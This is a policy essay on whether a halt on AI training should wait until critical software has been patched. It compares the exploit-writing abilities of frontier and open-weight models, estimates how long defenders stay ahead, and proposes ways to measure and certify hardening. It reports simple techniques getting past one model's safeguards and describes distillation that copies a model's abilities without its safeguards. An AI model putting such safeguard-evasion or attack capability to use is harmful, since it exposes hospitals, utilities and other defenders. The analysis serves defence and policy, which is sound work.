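Later Anthropic models provide better evidence than either argument. Anthropic says it chose not to train Opus 4.8 or its successor, Opus 5, on cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, compares both models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview and Anthropic's stronger model for cybersecurity.

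| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry points in open-source software where the model found a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits from the same test | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Working exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks in several stages, share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

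Without deliberate cyber training, Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. It was also far better than Opus 4.8 at exploiting them, closing about 30% to 75% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on tests of exploitation and staged attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. The early version completed one full network attack in eight of ten attempts. The networks had no human defenders, so the results are better for comparing the models than for predicting what they could do against a real company.

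Less capable models fit the same pattern. Sonnet 5, a smaller model that Anthropic also didn't optimise for cyber tasks, wrote no complete exploits for Chrome's engine and completed 3.3% of the staged attacks.

This is good evidence that general training produces much of the ability, especially the ability to find flaws, but something else may contribute to exploitation. Opus 5 matches or beats Mythos 5 on many general tests, so if exploit writing depended only on general skill, we might expect Opus 5 to do it about as well. Mythos 5 could be better at it because it has some general strength that those tests miss, or because Anthropic trained it on cyber tasks. Carlini and colleagues deny such training for Mythos Preview, but their denial doesn't cover its successor, Mythos 5.

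A model that was not deliberately trained to hack may still have learned hacking skills from its training data. Anthropic trained Opus 5 on public web pages, with knowledge up to May 2026, and on data generated by other models. The web pages presumably included vulnerability reports and published fixes, and the generated data could have passed on skills from a model that was better at hacking. A sprint's public results will also reach the training data of later general-purpose models, whether or not their developers want models that are better at hacking. The same concern led OpenAI to build its second exploit test for Astra.

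Some evidence also suggests that developers can change a model's cyber skill separately from its general skill. According to ITPro, Anthropic said it had experimented with reducing cyber capabilities while training Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the model was more capable overall than Opus 4.6 but had similar cyber ability. We don't know how much better it would have been at hacking without the intervention. But Opus 5 later improved sharply at hacking without any cyber training.

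*CyberFactory* shows the separation in the other direction, because its cyber training nearly doubled the CyberGym score of Qwen 3.5, an already capable general model. But Kimi K2.7, a general-purpose model, scored 51.7%, 22 points above Qwen 3.5, so choosing a better general model achieved most of the gain from targeted training. By July Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because its best models were at or near the maximum score, so the test can't be used to measure what targeted training would add at the frontier.

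Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview shortly after Anthropic released Mythos 5. It reported sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. We would expect two companies to reach the same level if the ability came from general progress, but both could also have started training on cyber tasks.

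General training probably accounts for most of the improvement in finding flaws, and a mixture of general and targeted training could account for the improvement in exploiting them. Either way, the sprint has at most a modest effect on frontier models, because the companies train on far more than security work and already have thousands of cyber exercises.

The source of cyber ability matters more for the scope of the halt. If it comes mainly from general training, the halt has to stop large general-purpose runs. If targeted training adds a lot, the halt must also cover the cheaper work of adding cyber skills to existing models. Beren expected open models to reach Mythos Preview's level within a year this way, because he thought progress was limited by a lack of good training environments, not of computing power. GLM 5.3 came close within four months, though we can't tell how much of that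 came from cyber training. A rule that applies only above some amount of computing power could miss such work.

### What would settle it

The cleanest experiment would finish training two copies of the same partly trained model. One copy would get the usual reinforcement learning, and the other would get the same amount with some coding tasks replaced by cyber tasks. Researchers would then test both on vulnerabilities discovered after training ended, scoring finding and exploiting separately. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is a poor substitute because the models may differ in size and in many other ways.

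Developers could also publish results from checkpoints, the copies they save during training. General improvement is the more likely cause if cyber scores rise smoothly along with coding scores, while a jump soon after the model starts on cyber tasks would suggest that those tasks caused it. They could also filter vulnerability reports out of the early training text to measure how much a model learns just by reading about past flaws.

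Outsiders need some way to check such results, because a company has a reason to play down its cyber training if it wants to keep training, and to exaggerate it if it wants a narrow rule instead of a broad halt. Xiaomi published the share of each kind of task in its training mix, and frontier developers could do the same without revealing the tasks. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be well placed to confirm the figures if their agreements let them see the training data.

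If the two copies performed about equally well, defenders could publish their findings without much worry about how trainers use them, and a halt that spared general coding models would fail. If the copy with cyber tasks performed much better, developers could drop those tasks without ending the sprint or waiting for a halt.

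## Should the halt wait for the hardening?

A training halt leaves existing models running, so Mozilla could keep searching Firefox with Mythos Preview after one began. Defenders could do the hardening then, and anyone who wants to delay the halt has to explain what the extra months of training would add.

There are three plausible reasons to delay the halt until critical software has been hardened. Defenders might need a better model than the ones they have. The halt might in practice also limit the use of existing models. Or governments and companies might agree to stop only once their own software is safer. How strong these reasons are depends partly on how long defenders stay ahead of attackers and how long a fix takes to reach the machines that need it.

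### Three possible orders

Instead of hardening and then halting, planners could halt at once and harden during the halt, or keep training and give defenders each new model before anyone else.

| Order | What it assumes | Who would favour it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden, then halt | Defenders finish before attackers have equal models, and developers then stop as promised | People who want one or two more models for defence but fear the ones after that | The hardening never counts as finished, or a dangerous model arrives first |
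| Halt now, harden during the halt | Existing models are good enough, defenders keep access to them, and the halt covers every serious developer | Lifland and others who want a pause as soon as possible, though not for the sake of software | A developer outside the halt trains a stronger model, and defenders have nothing to match it |
| Keep training, defenders get each model first | Defenders install the fixes before attackers get a similar model | OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers | Installing the fixes takes longer than the head start lasts, and the next model repeats the problem |

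Giving defenders each model first is roughly what AI companies do now. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, calls it one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI calls its version "controlled acceleration".

To show how this order could go wrong, Ee and Kraprayoon compare the defenders' head start to a Covid lockdown, which gave countries time to make and distribute vaccines. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker and many old people had not taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon think restricted access to AI models could also end with defenders unprepared unless governments use the time. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into tools that a water utility can run,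 and send engineers to install them. They acknowledge that the head start also delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

The comparison applies equally to a halt, which is a longer lockdown. If nobody patches the software during the halt, it will be just as vulnerable at the end as at the start.

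Another weakness of giving defenders each model first is that wide access may shorten their head start. Meserole describes "adversarial distillation", in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one and so copies much of its ability without its safeguards. Wider access for defenders gives rivals more chances to copy a new model this way, though Meserole does not draw this conclusion.

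### How long the head start lasted

On 5 May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's guess that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" Anthropic's and that other AI laboratories were one to three months behind. He said defenders had roughly six to twelve months to fix the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic had found. That period would end between November 2026 and May 2027. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, similarly forecast in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* that China could have models at the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner.

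The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic found that it built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also tested its safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models.

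The first Glasswing partners therefore had a head start of four to five months. The 150 organisations that joined on 2 June, including power and water suppliers, had less than three months.

GLM 5.3 doesn't match the frontier at everything. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that it did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail depend on what the tests measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM 5.3's predecessor, GLM 5.2, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does, it was about as good as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only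 as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged that GLM 5.2 lagged behind the American frontier.

CAISI put GLM 5.3 about four months behind that frontier, according to Lbath and colleagues. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assessed the same model using an index of cyber benchmarks compiled by Epoch AI. Lbath and colleagues also made two broader estimates, one from twelve security benchmarks and the other from the dates when each ability was first documented on real software.

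| Estimate | Open-weight models trail by |
|---|---|
| Fasano and colleagues, building exploits (GLM 5.3) | about 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber capabilities (GLM 5.3) | about 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks and long attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, index of cyber benchmarks (GLM 5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, first documented use | about 10 to 14 months |

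Lbath and colleagues treat the last figure as an upper bound, because a model can have an ability for months before anyone publishes evidence of it. Their eight-month figure covers models since 2024, and the gap has narrowed since then. AISI measured the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. Four months is the safest figure for planning a sprint, because it comes from the ability that matters most to an attacker, and because overestimating the head start leaves people exposed.

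### Adding up the months

The head start is long enough only if defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the fixes within it. The table below combines the times given earlier for each stage. The short search is Anthropic's first search of Firefox, and the long one is Glasswing's first round. The browser's repair time is the middle of Chrome's range for flaws that AI systems report.

Installation varies the most. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial control equipment, in which only 15% install patches monthly or more often. Organisations in most sectors patch quarterly or less often, and nearly half of those surveyed blamed a lack of staff or the fear of stopping operations. The table uses a plant that patches every quarter, which is more often than many organisations do.

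| Software | Search | Repair | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 14 days | 21 days | 27 days, for half of machines | 62 days (2 months) |
| Plant that patches every quarter | 42 days | 100 days | up to 91 days | up to 233 days (under 8 months) |
| Company computers | 42 days | 100 days | 180 days, for 90% of machines | 322 days (10.6 months) |
| Hospital equipment | 42 days | 100 days | 491 days | 633 days (21 months) |

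With a four-month lag, only the browser is ready in time. With an eight-month lag, the plant is also ready, though only just, while company computers are about two and a half months late and hospital equipment is more than a year late. Amodei's upper limit of twelve months would have been enough for company computers but not for hospital equipment.

These totals are rough. A flaw found on the first day of the search skips most of the first stage, but company computers would still need 280 days. The installation times for computers come from older studies, and firms that now install updates automatically may be much faster. On the other hand, the totals leave out the wait before a finding reaches its maintainer, and they include only flaws that somebody fixes, which excludes most of Anthropic's open-source reports.

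### What waiting does to the timing

A longer list of models makes matters worse because a new model can find flaws that earlier ones could not. If T is the time from search to installation and L is the attackers' lag, people are exposed to those flaws for T − L months. On company computers that is 10.6 − 4, or 6.6 months.

IAPS cites a UK government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. If a notably stronger model appears that often, each period of exposure begins before the previous one ends. Suppose new models appear in months 0, 4 and 8. Attackers have their equivalents in months 4, 8 and 12, but most companies don't finish installing the fixes until about months 10.6, 14.6 and 18.6. From month 4 onwards, there are always flaws that attackers can find and companies have not patched. Giving defenders each model first keeps them ahead only where fixes are installed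 before attackers have an equivalent model (T is shorter than L), as they are for browsers.

A halt breaks this cycle if it covers everyone, including open-weight developers. Attackers are then left with the models they already have, while defenders can use stronger closed models to fix flaws that attackers may never find. Each month of waiting lets the attackers' models improve further before the halt.

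For example, if every developer had stopped training on 1 July 2026, attackers would probably have had nothing much better than GLM 5.2, which AISI found about as good on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 could rarely turn a flaw into a working exploit. In fact, anyone could use GLM 5.3 by the end of August. Glasswing's partners would have lost little from a halt, because they already had Mythos Preview and could have kept using it.

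That example assumes a halt on every kind of training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model uses the same base as GLM 5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the usually cheaper stages that follow pretraining on a large body of text. Post-training alone more than doubled GLM 5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. A halt on large pretraining runs, the stage Anthropic delayed in November, would not have stopped this.

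If only the leading American companies stopped, open-weight developers would match the last frontier model after four to eight months and then go past it. Defenders and attackers would get each later model on the same day, so exposure on company computers would last the full 10.6 months for each model instead of six and a half. New models might come more slowly, because open-weight developers would have nobody ahead to copy from, but we don't know how much of their progress depends on copying. A partial halt could therefore help or hurt defenders, whether or not a sprint comes first.

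### Do defenders need a better model?

Existing models still have many flaws to find, although the most natural reason to wait for a better model is that each new one has found flaws its predecessor missed. SC Media reports that Z.ai used GLM 5.3 to discover 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. The figures come from Z.ai, which had a product to sell. Lbath and colleagues cite a check on another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found that 94.5% of the model's reports on one program in everyday use were correct.

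Anyone can download open-weight models, so defenders would still have them during a halt. Defenders can also use the stronger closed models that developers have already trained.

A better model also does little for the slowest stages. The share of reachable flaws that a sprint removes from an average machine is roughly

share found × share fixed × share installed

Suppose a sweep finds 80% of the flaws that today's models could find, maintainers fix 25% of those, and half the machines have the fix after a month. The sprint would then have removed 10% of the flaws from the average machine. A perfect search would raise that figure to 12.5%. If maintainers instead fixed 71%, the share that OSS-Fuzz reached with its reports, the figure would be 28%. The formula treats every flaw as equally dangerous and equally likely to get a fix, so it is only a guide to where the effort should go.

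The available evidence doesn't favour delaying the halt to get a model that writes better patches. Lbath and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, fixed 80% of the real vulnerabilities in a benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%. If much stronger models are barely better at repair, the next one probably won't clear the backlog either. The benchmark doesn't measure whether busy maintainers would accept the patches, which is the harder part, but a stronger model wouldn't obviously give volunteers more time.

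A more specific version of this argument is stronger. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that developers could train models for tasks that help defenders more than attackers, such as testing patches, sorting reports and listing which machines run which software. A halt that covered post-training would prevent this. Planners could exempt narrowly defensive training, but the exemption would be hard to police. Z.ai wrote in its model card that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, so even a developer may not know in advance what a round of training will produce.

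Delaying the halt to give defenders a stronger model would not remove the risk that a developer breaks the halt and trains a better one. A developer who does so in 2028 can outdo a model from 2027 as easily as one from 2026, so supporters of waiting who worry about this could use the same argument to justify waiting for one more model every time. Hardening doesn't depend on a new model, and the fixes would make the cheat's model less useful whether defenders installed them before the halt or during it.

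### Would a halt take existing models away?

A training halt doesn't limit the use of models, but a badly written law could restrict both training and use, and governments have already restricted models for other reasons. In June 2026 the US restricted Anthropic's top models. One day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released GLM 5.2. It scored 51 on a composite index of economically useful tasks, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5. Attackers and defenders who lost access to an American model could switch to a fairly close substitute almost immediately.

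Limits on use restrict defenders more than attackers. A hospital or bank may have rules against running a Chinese model on its systems, but a criminal doesn't. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

There is a good case for limiting who can use the strongest closed models to attack, but a poor one for a halt that takes them away from maintainers. Delaying the halt until the hardening is done wouldn't solve that problem, because new code keeps introducing flaws. Defenders will have to keep looking for them after the sprint, and losing their models would hurt them in 2028 just as it would in 2026. The terms of the halt should instead let defenders keep using the models.

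Open-weight models would be a partial safeguard against a badly written halt. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai presented GLM 5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on access to Mythos Preview, arguing that open-source developers and small teams should have strong defensive tools too. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model, and tests by Fasano and colleagues showed that they are right. But GLM 5.3's weights are already public, so the argument now matters mainly for the next release.

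### Does agreement depend on the hardening?

Politicians or companies may refuse to halt until they feel protected. A government that fears attacks on its power grid might not want to give up the next defensive model while the grid is still vulnerable. If so, a hardening sprint could win the support needed for a halt, and a halt would be possible only after that sprint.

That could turn out to be true, but more patches in Linux and hospital scanners would not answer the objections that the main opponents of a halt have raised. Amodei worries about authoritarian states, and Altman and Brockman want the benefits of smarter AI. IAPS wants the US to keep export controls on computing power because it sees AI-driven hacking as a contest between states.

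An agreement would take a long time to negotiate, and defenders can start hardening software without one, as Glasswing did. The practical course would be to harden and negotiate at the same time, and let the halt begin whenever the parties agree. The argument for delaying the halt would be serious if a government whose participation mattered offered to halt only after a certain list of systems was secure. Planners would then have to weigh the months lost against the chance that the government would keep its promise. That chance might be poor, because the government would have gained a stronger model in the meantime.

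### Why every trigger has a flaw

If planners accept one of these reasons and decide to wait, they have to choose whether to wait for a capability threshold, a hardening target or a date, and each fails in a different way.

A threshold set at OpenAI's Critical level would already be too late, since OpenAI says Astra has crossed it. A higher threshold would have the same problem, because developers measure a model's ability only after training it. When Z.ai noticed how good GLM 5.3 had become, it gave the public two weeks' warning, but a typical repair takes about fourteen weeks.

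A forecast could trigger the halt earlier than a test could. Meserole argues that recent progress should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and predicted a top score of 87% by early 2026. The leading models then scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview reached 93%. If progress is that regular, a rule could stop training when the trend puts the next model over the threshold.

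But that forecast was about ordinary coding, and cyberattack ability has grown less regularly. AISI described the April models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. The number of Firefox exploits rose from 2 to 181 in one step. Amodei also guessed that China would reach that level no earlier than November, but Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 almost three months before then. A halt triggered by a forecast would therefore need a wide margin for error, and a margin wide enough to catch Mythos Preview would have halted training early in 2026.

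Defenders may never reach a hardening target, and a developer that can train until they do gains time whenever the work goes slowly. It can slow the work without sabotage by assigning its best engineers to other projects.

A fixed date avoids that incentive, but the halt would then begin regardless of how well the software has been hardened. This matters much less if defenders keep hardening it after training stops.

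Planners can also use the target to decide when training may resume, instead of when it must stop. Developers who want to train again would then have a reason to speed up hardening by lending the staff and test machines that maintainers lack. Lifland and others who worry mainly about misaligned AI would not accept secure software as a sufficient reason to resume, but it could be one condition among several. However, companies would press for an early certificate, so whoever signs it needs to be independent of them.

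### What to measure

Somebody has to measure progress toward the target, whether reaching it starts the halt or ends it. Three measures correspond to the three shares in the formula above.

**Share of reports fixed.** A certifier could take all the serious flaws confirmed and reported in a given month and calculate what share have a released fix 90 days later. Grouping by month matters because recent reports lower a cumulative share even when maintainers are working well. Anthropic's 25% for reviewed reports is cumulative, so the 90-day figure might be higher or lower. Finders could inflate the share by reporting only flaws that are easy to fix, and maintainers who fix flaws without announcing it would lower it, so the certifier should check a random sample against the code.

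The **installation rate** is the share of machines that run the fixed version 30, 90 and 180 days after its release. Vendors of browsers and operating systems often have these figures from their update servers. For systems connected to the internet, a scanner can check the version from outside. IAPS notes that CISA already runs scans that help thousands of organisations find unpatched systems. Checking isolated equipment in a power station requires an inspector or an honest report. The slowest installers matter more than the average, so each critical sector needs its own figure. Otherwise, a rule that requires 90% installation could still leave out every hospital.

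**New finds per repeated sweep.** The certifier freezes one version of the code, runs the same model over it repeatedly with the same budget, and counts only serious flaws that no earlier sweep had found. Suppose three sweeps find 1,000, 400 and 160 new flaws. Each finds 40% as many as the one before. If that ratio, r, continues to hold, all later sweeps together would find

160 × r / (1 − r) = 160 × 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 107

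The three sweeps would then have found 1,560 of about 1,667 flaws, or 94%. This "share found" covers only flaws that this model can detect, so the last sweep should use a different and preferably stronger model. It also excludes code written after the freeze, which needs its own regular sweep. If the ratio rises from one sweep to the next, the easy flaws are running out and the estimated total is too low.

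As an illustration, a target might require fixes for 90% of serious reports within 90 days, installation on 90% of machines in each critical sector within 180 days, and fewer than 5% of flaws remaining according to the sweep estimate. At today's rates of repair and installation, critical software is far from meeting such a target, and a halt that waited for it would not begin for years.

### Who could certify it

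AI companies have the best models and the most data, but they shouldn't certify that software has been hardened when the result decides whether they may train. The evaluators now embedded in Anthropic and OpenAI are more independent and could confirm that training has stopped, but they can't check whether the software running a water company's pumps has been hardened.

A government testing body makes more sense for the sweeps. CAISI has already assessed GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3, and AISI does similar work in the UK. But both test how well models attack, not how many vulnerabilities are left to find in a given program, and they would need a legal right to use unreleased models. CISA is better placed to measure installation. IAPS argues that most evaluations still rely on what developers report about themselves, and it wants Congress to fund CAISI and set up a Bureau of Cyber Statistics to track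 incidents. Such a bureau could also publish the fix and installation figures. Ideally, one body would take the measurements and another would decide what follows from them, so that the measurers have no stake in the answer.

Someone would also need the power to act on the result. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed that the US government should be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The company said this went beyond current law and the proposals then before Congress. The paper also recommended a government office to track frontier cyber capabilities, and public work to harden the software that the internet runs on. But a power over deployment cannot enforce a training halt, and the proposal doesn't make any decision about models depend on how secure software has become.

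The proposal would also have missed the Z.ai model that closed the window in August. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue for 2025 at $105 million. Unless Z.ai spent more than nine times that on AI research, the proposal would not have covered it even if it were an American company. Because Z.ai is Chinese, binding it would also require an international agreement.

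Amodei's legislative proposals of November go further, because they would let the government block training as well as release. A regulator could reasonably count unpatched hospitals and power stations as part of the risk to the public, and use the three measures as evidence in its decision. But it would not have to wait for them: it could block a training run because of what the model is likely to do, and use the measures later to judge whether the software had become safe enough for the run to go ahead.
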